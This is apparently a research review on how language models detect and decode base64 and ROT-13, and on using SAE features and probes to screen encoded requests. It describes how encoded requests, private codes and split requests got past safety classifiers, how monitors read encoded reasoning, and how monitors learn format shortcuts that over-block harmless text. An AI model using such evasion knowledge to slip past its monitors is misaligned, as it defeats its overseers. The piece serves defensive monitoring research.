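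Models with other tokenizers offer a further test. Some tokenizers, such as Llama 2's, give every digit its own token, so a digit in random base64 is about equally likely after a digit and after a letter. Making different predictions in the two cases would then do little to lower the model's loss. If an SAE for such a model still had separate features for letters and digits in base64, with the same logit weights, the sparsity penalty would be the more likely cause of the split.

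The case for A/1/1544 is less developed. The tokenizer's rule about digits can't explain why the feature responds to encoded ASCII text, but Bricken and colleagues don't describe a prediction that sets it apart from the other two. Encoded text and encoded random data have different likely continuations, so a separate unit could be useful to the model. To test this, a researcher could remove the feature's contribution while the model processes both kinds of string and check whether the predictions get worse mainly for the encoded text.

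## Telling recognition of an encoding from decoding of its content

A base64 feature shows that a model's activations distinguish base64 from other text. It doesn't show that the model can decode the message; a person can recognise written Hungarian without understanding it. The feature A/1/1544 seems to come closer to decoding, because it responds to base64 that encodes ASCII text, which is a property of the decoded content. However, a model could distinguish encoded text from encoded random data without decoding any letters.

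### Three zero bits in every group

The zero bit at the start of every ASCII byte restricts more than the first character of a group. If four base64 characters encode ASCII text, three of their 24 bits must be zero:

```
              1st char   2nd char   3rd char   4th char
any ASCII      0xxxxx     xx0xxx     xxxx0x     xxxxxx
Q2F0 (Cat)     010000     110110     000101     110100
```

Each zero rules out half of the base64 alphabet at its position. The first character must be A to Z or a to f. The second must be A to H, Q to X, g to n, w to z or 0 to 3. The third must come from alternate pairs of the alphabet, such as A and B, E and F, or I and J. The fourth can be any character in it.

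A random group meets all three conditions with probability 1/8. Four random groups in a row all meet them with probability 1/4,096, so 16 characters are usually enough to tell encoded text from random data. A reader who doesn't know where the groups start has to try all four starting points, but would still mistake random data for encoded text only about once in a thousand strings.

A cruder method is to count characters without tracking their positions in the groups. The characters q, r, u, v, 6, 7, + and / break all three conditions, so in encoded ASCII they can appear only in the fourth position. If all 128 ASCII codes were equally common, each of these eight would make up one character in 256, compared with one in 64 in random data. Counting characters gives about a fifth as much evidence per character as checking positions, so it would take about 80 characters to match the evidence from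 16.

A model could also recognise common fragments. ICAgICAg, the token that encodes six spaces and strongly activates A/1/1544, hardly ever occurs in encoded random data. A feature that fired on a few hundred such fragments would separate the two kinds of string fairly well.

Bricken and colleagues didn't test how the model tells the two apart, so these are only possible explanations. They are more plausible than decoding for a model with one layer and 512 neurons. A researcher could test them by encoding four kinds of data, for which they make different predictions:

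| What the string encodes | Feature for zero bits | Feature for common fragments | Feature for decoded words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English sentences | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Random ASCII characters | Fires | Mostly silent | Silent |
| Arabic sentences | Mostly silent | Mostly silent | Fires if the model can read them |
| Random bytes | Mostly silent | Silent | Silent |

The encoded Arabic sentences are useful because they have meaning but break the zero-bit pattern, since both bytes of an Arabic letter begin with a 1 bit.

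### What decoding requires

To decode a group, a model has to combine parts of neighbouring characters. If the four characters stand for the numbers $n_1$ to $n_4$, the three bytes are

$$4n_1+\lfloor n_2/16\rfloor,\qquad 16\,(n_2 \bmod 16)+\lfloor n_3/4\rfloor,\qquad 64\,(n_3 \bmod 4)+n_4$$

where $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ means rounding down and mod gives the remainder. For Q2F0, the numbers are 16, 54, 5 and 52. The first byte is 64 + 3 = 67, the second is 96 + 1 = 97 and the third is 64 + 52 = 116, which spell "Cat". No byte depends on one character alone.

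The model also has to know where each group starts, because a word has three different encodings, one for each position in the groups of three bytes:

```
spaces before "Cat"     base64
0                       Q2F0
1                       IENhdA==
2                       ICBDYXQ=
3                       ICAgQ2F0
```

With three spaces, the word lines up with the groups and its encoding is again Q2F0. Tokens make decoding harder because their boundaries needn't match the group boundaries. The model receives each token as a unit, so it must have learned which characters the token contains before it can combine them.

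ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, is much simpler than base64. "Cat" always becomes "Png", whatever comes before it. A model can learn ROT-13 as a table of 26 letters, and it can also learn common words whole. Learning whole words works to some extent for base64 too, but the model would need three versions of each word, and the characters at the edges of the word would still vary with the neighbouring letters.

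### How well models decode

Chat models could answer questions in base64 by early 2024. In *LLMs Understand Base64*, Hartmann showed that models such as ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered "What is 2 + 3?" and "What is the capital of Finland?", though they sometimes replied in base64 or only decoded the question. A correct answer shows that the model recovered some of the content, but not that it can decode any string. For example, both encoded questions begin with V2hhdCBpcy, the encoding of "What is", which a model may well have seen in training.

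*Base64Bench* (2025) tested models on less predictable data. Models had to encode and decode 50 samples of each of 34 types of text, from common words to random keys, for a total of 3,400 tasks. They answered without tools or prior reasoning, except GPT-5, which could only be set to "minimal" reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with exactly correct answers on 75.9% of tasks, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 73.7% and GPT-5 with 65.8%. Many errors were small. When answers with up to about one wrong character in twenty counted as correct, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 91.6%.

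Long random strings were the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded strings of about 130 random characters perfectly 58% of the time and encoded them perfectly 42% of the time. If its decoding errors were independent, its accuracy would be about 99.6% per character. At that rate, it would decode a 1,700-character string perfectly less than once in a thousand attempts. Long strings may therefore be hard simply because they have more chances for error. In the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded one private key of about that length, and no model encoded one.

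The model can't have memorised these random strings, but it might still look up each group in a learned table. For strings of letters and digits, the table would need 62³ (about 238,000) entries. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the model calculates the bits. Smaller models seem to depend more on familiar text, since they decoded some common words and technical phrases but did poorly on random characters.

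These scores are out of date. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026), three small commercial models each recovered at least 86 of the 87 base64 messages used as a control.

Tests with ordinary words can overstate decoding ability because a model can guess part of the answer. In one example from *GardenBench* (2026), a set of short daily tests, the model has to turn HOZBVW into SLAYED by reversing the alphabet. A model that decoded only the first four letters could probably guess the other two. Random strings prevent such guessing, and misspelled words would make it harder.

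Errors in the encoding can also show whether a model relies on familiar words. A commenter on *Base64Bench* reported that models are hardly affected by a missing or extra character, although the error shifts all the later groups and makes an ordinary decoder produce nonsense. The benchmark's author replied that the model may be matching the damaged string to familiar words. If so, it should fail on a damaged encoding of random letters, which would be easy to test.

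### Reading ROT-13 from a model's activations

A model's answers can show that it decoded a message, but not where or how. To look inside the model, researchers can use the *logit lens*, which treats the activations of a middle layer as if they came from the last one. For the residual stream $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, it calculates

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

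where $W_U$ is the matrix that normally turns the final activations into logits. The result is a probability for each token in the vocabulary. *J-Space*, an introduction to such methods, calls this the simplest way to inspect an intermediate layer. It works only to the extent that the middle layer represents tokens in the same directions as the last layer does.

*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) applied the logit lens to a model that reasons in ROT-13. Fang and Marks collected reasoning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, converted it to ROT-13 but left the final answers in English, and trained the model on about 85,500 of these examples. They then asked the model 50 questions, each about the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. One question described the person as the first American woman in space,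 so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. The model answered 72% of the 50 questions correctly.

Although the model was writing in ROT-13, the logit lens often showed the English word the model was about to complete. The probability of the correct English word was low at layer 40 and highest around layer 58 of 80. When the model was asked about the president in 1905, the logit lens at layer 58 showed fragments such as "find out where Roosevelt was born".

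Fang and Marks also tried to reconstruct the whole reasoning without using the cipher. They took the most likely token at each step, dropped repeated words and asked a small Llama model to turn the result into readable English. A larger Llama model then rated from 0 to 10 how closely this matched the true reasoning. Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40, and keeping only tokens above a confidence threshold improved them further. Averaging over neighbouring layers made little difference. The small model may have filled some gaps by guessing, so the raw tokens are better evidence of what the activations contain.

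In a second test, they used directions calculated from plain English. To get a direction for "Sally Ride", for example, they took the model's activations on the name and subtracted its average activations on unrelated words. Activations on the encoded reasoning were most similar to these directions near mentions of the person or state. The difference from a random control was largest around layer 20, well before the layer where the logit lens was most accurate. The same directions therefore represented these concepts, at least in part, in both English and ROT-13.

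This is evidence about content, which a feature for ROT-13 alone couldn't provide, but it concerns a model writing an encoded message more than reading one. The model presumably has to represent Roosevelt in some form before it writes the cipher for "Roosevelt", and its later steps may use that representation without decoding the written text. The training also makes English representations likely, because the examples were translations of the model's own English reasoning and changed its weights only slightly. Fang and Marks warn that a model that developed its own code through reinforcement learning might be harder to interpret.

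Models can struggle to reason even in a simple cipher. Before training their own model, Fang and Marks tried prompting Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models to reason in ROT-13. None could do so legibly, even when asked for the capital of Hawaii, though Claude 3.5 Haiku could. This failure doesn't show that the four models can't read ROT-13, because reasoning in it also requires writing it.

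### Other evidence on encoded content

The most direct evidence on base64 is informal. *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026) describes an experiment in which Evan Maunder gave a model the same sentence in English, Mandarin and base64 and compared the activations at every layer. The activations became similar in the early layers, stayed nearly identical through the middle of the model and separated again near the end. We would expect this if the model decoded the sentence early and worked on its meaning in the middle layers.

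High similarity can also have another cause. Suppose all activation vectors share a large component, so that two unrelated sentences give (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, even though the second component, the only part that depends on the sentence, has opposite signs. Ruling this out requires comparing the base64 sentence with unrelated sentences as well. The author later made this comparison for two languages and found that, by layer 10, sentences with the same content in different languages were more similar than sentences with different content in the same language. The description doesn't include the same control for base64.

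Newer versions of the logit lens can reveal content in earlier layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which first estimates how a change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position $t$ in them, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The lens applies the usual output steps to $J_\ell\mathbf{h}_\ell$ instead of $\mathbf{h}_\ell$. This shows which words the activation tends to make the model produce now or later. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a protein's raw sequence, and the lens showed words for the protein's biological function.

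A protein sequence, like DNA, is a string of letters whose format is easy to recognise. If the Jacobian lens shows words for the protein's function, the model went beyond the format, although it may have recognised a familiar sequence. The lens's output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model, and it covers only concepts that fit in one token. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) found that two lenses fitted on different text can give different tokens for the same activations, so a base64 study should repeat its readings with a second lens fitted on different text.

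### An experiment on base64

No published SAE or circuit study seems to have traced how a large model decodes base64. The closest precedent may be Tarng, Goel and Kauvar's *Visual Features Across Modalities*. They asked whether a model recognises the eyes in faces made from text, one drawn with keyboard characters and the other written as SVG, a code for drawing shapes. The equivalent for base64 would be a feature for Finland that fires on the English name and on all three of its encodings.

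The model has to be able to decode base64. Llama 3.1 8B has several public SAEs but decoded only some common words in *Base64Bench*. Llama 3.3 70B is a more promising candidate, and Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature dictionaries, lists an SAE for it. A researcher would first need to check that it answers a good range of encoded questions without writing out the decoded text. Otherwise, the content features might only respond to the model's own English translation.

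The researcher would then find features for countries, foods or other subjects in plain English and record whether they fire on new sentences in base64. Adding one or two spaces before a sentence gives the other two encodings. As a control, the researcher could shuffle the groups of four characters in each string. This preserves every group, and therefore the zero-bit pattern, but breaks up most words longer than three letters. A base64 feature should fire on both versions, but a feature for Finland should fire only on the original.

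Studies also need to control for length, because a base64 string's length reveals the message's length almost exactly. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on plain prompts to recognise harmful content in the activations of two safety classifiers, then applied them to encoded prompts. By an ordinary significance test, the probes seemed to work on 17 of 19 encodings for one classifier and 12 for the other. After the researchers accounted for prompt length, only 6 and 7 remained.

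Zhang and colleagues then calibrated the probes on encodings that the underlying model could not decode at all. Four encodings per classifier met this condition. This removed the most striking result of their first analysis, a cipher that a classifier seemed to represent but never blocked. The probes could also recognise particular prompts from training, so they tested the probes on encoded versions of prompts not used in training. None of the true ciphers gave a usable measurement. They call these cases "unmeasured" because a failed linear probe doesn't show that the model decoded nothing. Similarly, inactive features in a base64 study wouldn't show that the model failed to decode the text.

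If Finland features did fire on encoded text, a researcher could next give the model the encoded question about Finland's capital and replace the contribution of those features with that of the Norway features. If the answer changed from Helsinki to Oslo, the model would be using the decoded content. If the replacement worked in English but failed in base64, that would suggest that the model answers encoded questions through a different mechanism.

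Removing all the base64 features would test whether they contribute to decoding. If the model then failed on encoded questions but still answered the plain ones, the features might carry information that the decoding steps need. Removing equally active features unrelated to base64 would help rule out general damage. If removing the base64 features hardly changed accuracy on encoded questions, they might only mark the format, although other features could have made up for the loss.

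The intermediate steps are harder to find. Base64 encodings of random letters would be the best test material, because the model can't rely on known words. A probe could test whether the activations contain each character's position in its group of four, which the model needs for decoding, and whether later layers contain the decoded byte values. In *ALICE* (2025), a transformer built to solve substitution ciphers, early layers mainly track single-letter frequencies, and longer, word-like sequences emerge in later layers. A general language model may work differently, particularly on base64, where it has to combine characters before it has any letters.

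Probes can't show how one step leads to the next, but circuit tracing could. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku to follow how features in one layer affect features in later ones. If the model calculates the bytes, the path from the encoded string to "Finland" should pass through features for position and for individual letters, and much of that path should also be active on random strings. If the model looks up familiar fragments, the path should lead more directly from those fragments to the word and be largely inactive on random strings.

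## Using the features to screen encoded requests

In earlier models, safety training on plain text did not always carry over to encoded requests, so a model might refuse a request in English but answer the same request when it was encoded. An SAE feature for a format, such as base64, could flag encoded text so that a program can decode it and check the result. An SAE feature for content could screen requests without anyone decoding them, but it would have to fire on the same harmful subject in any encoding. Screening by content is much more demanding, because it works only if the model itself has recovered the content.

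### How deployed safeguards handle encodings

The safeguards that AI companies described in 2025 and 2026 rely on separate classifiers and on probes of raw activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic system in which one classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output as it appears. They generated training examples from written rules about what the model may discuss, then varied the examples by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code between the user and the model, because the output classifier can't decode text when only the input explains the code.

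Base64 is an easier case because anyone can decode it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an example of an encoding that can be understood from the output alone. The attacks that got past the older system used private codes, such as innocent names for chemicals, or split a request into pieces across a long text. The researchers therefore tried a single classifier that reads the output together with the input. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts to break this system, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one. The rate fell by about half, though two cases are too few to measure it precisely.

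The final version has two stages. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and the system combines both scores to make its decision. The probe uses the model's raw activations from all layers, not SAE features. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

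According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which pause the model's answer in higher-risk cases while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. A fast classifier also detects conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a model trained to reason about safety. The description of this design doesn't mention encodings, so it doesn't show how well the system handles base64.

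Google has deployed probes for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probe types generalised poorly from short inputs to long ones, so they designed new ones. The same problem could affect encoded text, because writing a short request in base64 can make it several times as long in tokens.

Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions using two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. This loss of accuracy gives some protection against complicated disguises, but probably less against base64 as models get better at decoding it.

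### Flagging the format

Checking a single format feature in an SAE with a ReLU encoder takes little compute, about as much as a linear probe on the same layer, because a monitor needs only that feature's row of the encoder matrix and its offset. In a TopK SAE, whether a feature fires depends on all the others. Tillman and Mossing (2025) avoided this in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* by replacing the TopK rule with a fixed threshold after training, which lets a monitor compute each feature separately.

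For standard base64, an ordinary program is probably a better screen than a format feature. The program can find long strings in the base64 alphabet, decode them and check whether the result is readable text. It also recovers the message, whereas the feature indicates only that encoded text is present.

A format feature could be more useful for a cipher that uses ordinary letters, or for strings like "CAT" that are ambiguous without context. But a dictionary may have no feature for a rare cipher or one that a user invents. Even for a common format, the monitor should combine several features, since the main one may miss part of the text.

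A flag from a base64 feature should lead to a check of the content, because base64 has many harmless uses, such as encoding email attachments and images in web pages. If one in a thousand requests with base64 were harmful, a system that refused every request with base64 would be wrong 999 times out of 1,000, even if it detected base64 perfectly.

### A test on translated and encoded prompts

In the most direct test of content features, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, October 2024). Some classifiers used SAE features and others used raw activations from the same layer. They trained the classifiers on artificial prompts, then tested them on other sets, including one they had translated into several languages and encodings, such as Korean,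 Hebrew and base64.

On this set, the feature-based classifier had an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The feature-based classifier therefore ranked about 4% of such pairs wrongly, and the raw-activation classifier about 10%. The difference was larger than on the same prompts before translation and encoding.

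This advantage has a plausible explanation, which the study didn't test. If the training prompts contain no base64, the base64 features never fire on them, and a classifier with an L1 penalty gives those features a weight of zero. The format then can't affect the score directly. With raw activations, the direction that represents base64 may overlap with the direction the classifier uses for harmful content, so encoding a prompt can raise or lower its score.

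The result doesn't show how well either classifier worked on base64, because the published figures combine all the languages and encodings. Suppose a tenth of the prompts in each class were in base64, and a classifier gave all of these the same middling score but separated the other prompts perfectly. It couldn't tell harmful base64 from harmless base64, but both prompts would be in base64 in only 1% of the pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, so its AUC would still be 0.995.

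Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Several of their choices affected performance. They trained the dictionary behind the 0.96 on a mix weighted heavily towards biology, which improved its features for that subject. They summarised each prompt by each feature's highest activation, a method called max-pooling. Max-pooling worked best on the artificial prompts, but using only the last token worked better on a set called "human". On that set, raw activations slightly outperformed features from an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet.

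They call raw activations a strong baseline and suggest that these may be preferable where performance matters more than interpreting the classifier. In the comparison they show, even the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct was about as useful as the features. They suspect that this remainder still contains traces of every feature, because the L1 penalty makes feature activations too small.

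### Evidence against SAEs for monitoring

Later studies mostly found that SAEs add little. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests in the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They tested the probes on new datasets and on jailbreaks kept out of the training data. A linear probe on raw activations had an AUC of about 0.999 on this test. Probes using around 20 SAE features did nearly as well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new data, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

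The SAE also seemed to lose relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations had an AUC on the new data 0.04 to 0.05 lower than one trained on the original activations. Training the SAE further on chat data improved the probes that used single features but closed only about half the gap. The team decided to lower the priority of SAE research, partly because of these results. The study didn't test encoded text separately, so it doesn't directly contradict the 0.96.

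In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on many classification tasks. SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. Simple methods without SAEs could also do some of the tasks SAEs had seemed promising for, such as combining evidence from many tokens.

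Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI were more positive. They trained an SAE with about 512,000 features on GPT-4o and tested probes for harassment, violence, false answers and sentiment. With enough training data, max-pooled SAE features usually beat raw activations on familiar kinds of text. But when they trained the probes on English and tested them on other languages, the SAE probes generalised worse than the raw-activation probes.

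This seems to conflict with the result on translated biology prompts, but the two tests differed. Bricken and colleagues translated a fixed set of prompts, so the content stayed the same, while the English and non-English texts in the OpenAI data may have differed in subject and style as well as language. The OpenAI SAE also had no extra training on text related to the tasks. An advantage on one translated set is therefore not a good reason to expect SAE features to generalise better across languages or encodings in general.

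### When a format becomes a shortcut

A classifier can learn to rely on format when harmful and harmless training examples come from different sources. Suppose that most of the base64 in the training data comes from collections of jailbreaks, and most of the source code comes from ordinary programming questions. A linear classifier may then give base64 features a positive weight and code features a negative one. With invented weights, this could produce the following scores:

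| Request | Score from content | Score from format | Total | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain text | −2 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Harmless, base64 | −2 | +3 | +1 | 73% |
| Harmful, plain text | +2 | 0 | +2 | 88% |
| Harmful, source code | +2 | −3 | −1 | 27% |

With a threshold of 50%, the classifier would block the harmless base64 and allow the harmful code. A test set from the same sources wouldn't reveal the problem, because its base64 would also usually be harmful and its code usually harmless.

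*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much such tests overstate performance. It combined 18 datasets, about 105,000 prompts in total, and trained classifiers to detect jailbreaks, harmful requests and instructions hidden in other data. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label prompts from these eleven correctly by identifying which dataset they came from.

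A classifier trained on the raw activations of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 on a standard test, which mixes examples from all datasets into both the training and test data. When Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. SAE features had a lower AUC of 0.838 on this stricter test, though they came from a slightly earlier layer. In Gemma 3 27B, SAE features did better than raw activations, with 76% accuracy compared with 68%.

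To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, $w_j$, with its weight after leaving out dataset $i$, $w_j^{(-i)}$:

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. If a base64 feature had a weight of 3 in the full classifier but only 0.3 without one collection of encoded jailbreaks, its value would be 0.1. Fomin counted features with values up to 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts in Llama and 44% in Gemma. With other cutoffs, the share for Llama ranged from 14% to 56%. The shortcuts included features for email formatting and for patterns in code.

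These features may not explain the fall in AUC. Removing the 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carried similar information. Fomin also removed the directions in the raw activations that best identified the datasets. This raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset, lowered it by 34 on another, and lowered it slightly overall. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help identify attacks too.

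SAE features make shortcuts easier to notice. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best features for separating their harmful and harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so they changed the formatting before training their final probes. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for academic formatting that their classifier treated as a sign that a prompt was harmless. They made three versions of each of 300 harmful prompts by adding text that activated this feature, and both the feature-based and the raw-activation classifier rated almost all of them harmless.

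Developers could prevent the simplest shortcut, classifying a request by its encoding, by putting the same harmful and harmless prompts into every encoding in the training data. They could then adapt Fomin's test by leaving one encoding out of training at a time. For instance, a classifier trained on plain text and ROT-13 would be tested on base64 without having learned whether base64 prompts in the dataset are usually harmful.

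### A refusal feature in English and Japanese

Another approach is to monitor a feature that is active when the model refuses a request, but the feature may play a different role in other languages. In an exploratory experiment with the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a researcher translated harmful prompts into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish and looked for features whose activation predicted refusal. An increase of one standard deviation in one feature's activation was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of refusal in English, but less than half the odds in Japanese. A monitor that treated this feature as a sign of refusal would often be wrong in Japanese.

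This is weak evidence that the feature changes its meaning. The dictionary had about 16,000 features, and the English result had a p-value of 0.014, so searching a few thousand features would produce dozens of results this strong by chance. Features that look good in English partly by luck will tend to look worse in any other language. The experiment also used a language model to label refusals from the first 30 tokens of each answer, which could miss any Japanese refusals that begin with a polite introduction. Nobody removed or increased the feature to see whether it affected refusals.

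The result still shows why a content feature needs testing in every language and encoding where a monitor would use it. If a model answers a harmful encoded request because its safety training didn't carry over, a refusal feature may be inactive, and a monitor that relies on it would miss the request. A feature for the harmful subject would be more useful, if the model represents that subject.

### Rare requests and false alarms

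Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged requests are harmful, a precision of 0.9%. For half of the flagged requests to be harmful, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. AUC doesn't show this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common harmful requests are.

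A second classifier could check the requests that the monitor flags. If it had the same error rates as the monitor, and its errors were independent of the monitor's, it would keep 81 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones. Precision would rise to about 45%, but nine more harmful requests would be missed. Anthropic explains in its account of the two-stage system that the first stage can raise more false alarms because it passes requests on instead of refusing them.

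In practice, the two stages' errors are not fully independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe works well alongside a classifier. But if both stages treated base64 as suspicious, they would make the same mistakes on harmless encoded files. Decoding the text before the second check would reduce this risk.

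More false alarms are acceptable when a missed request could cause more harm. Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to block some harmless requests, with a larger safety margin than for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol can inconvenience harmless users, and lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model.
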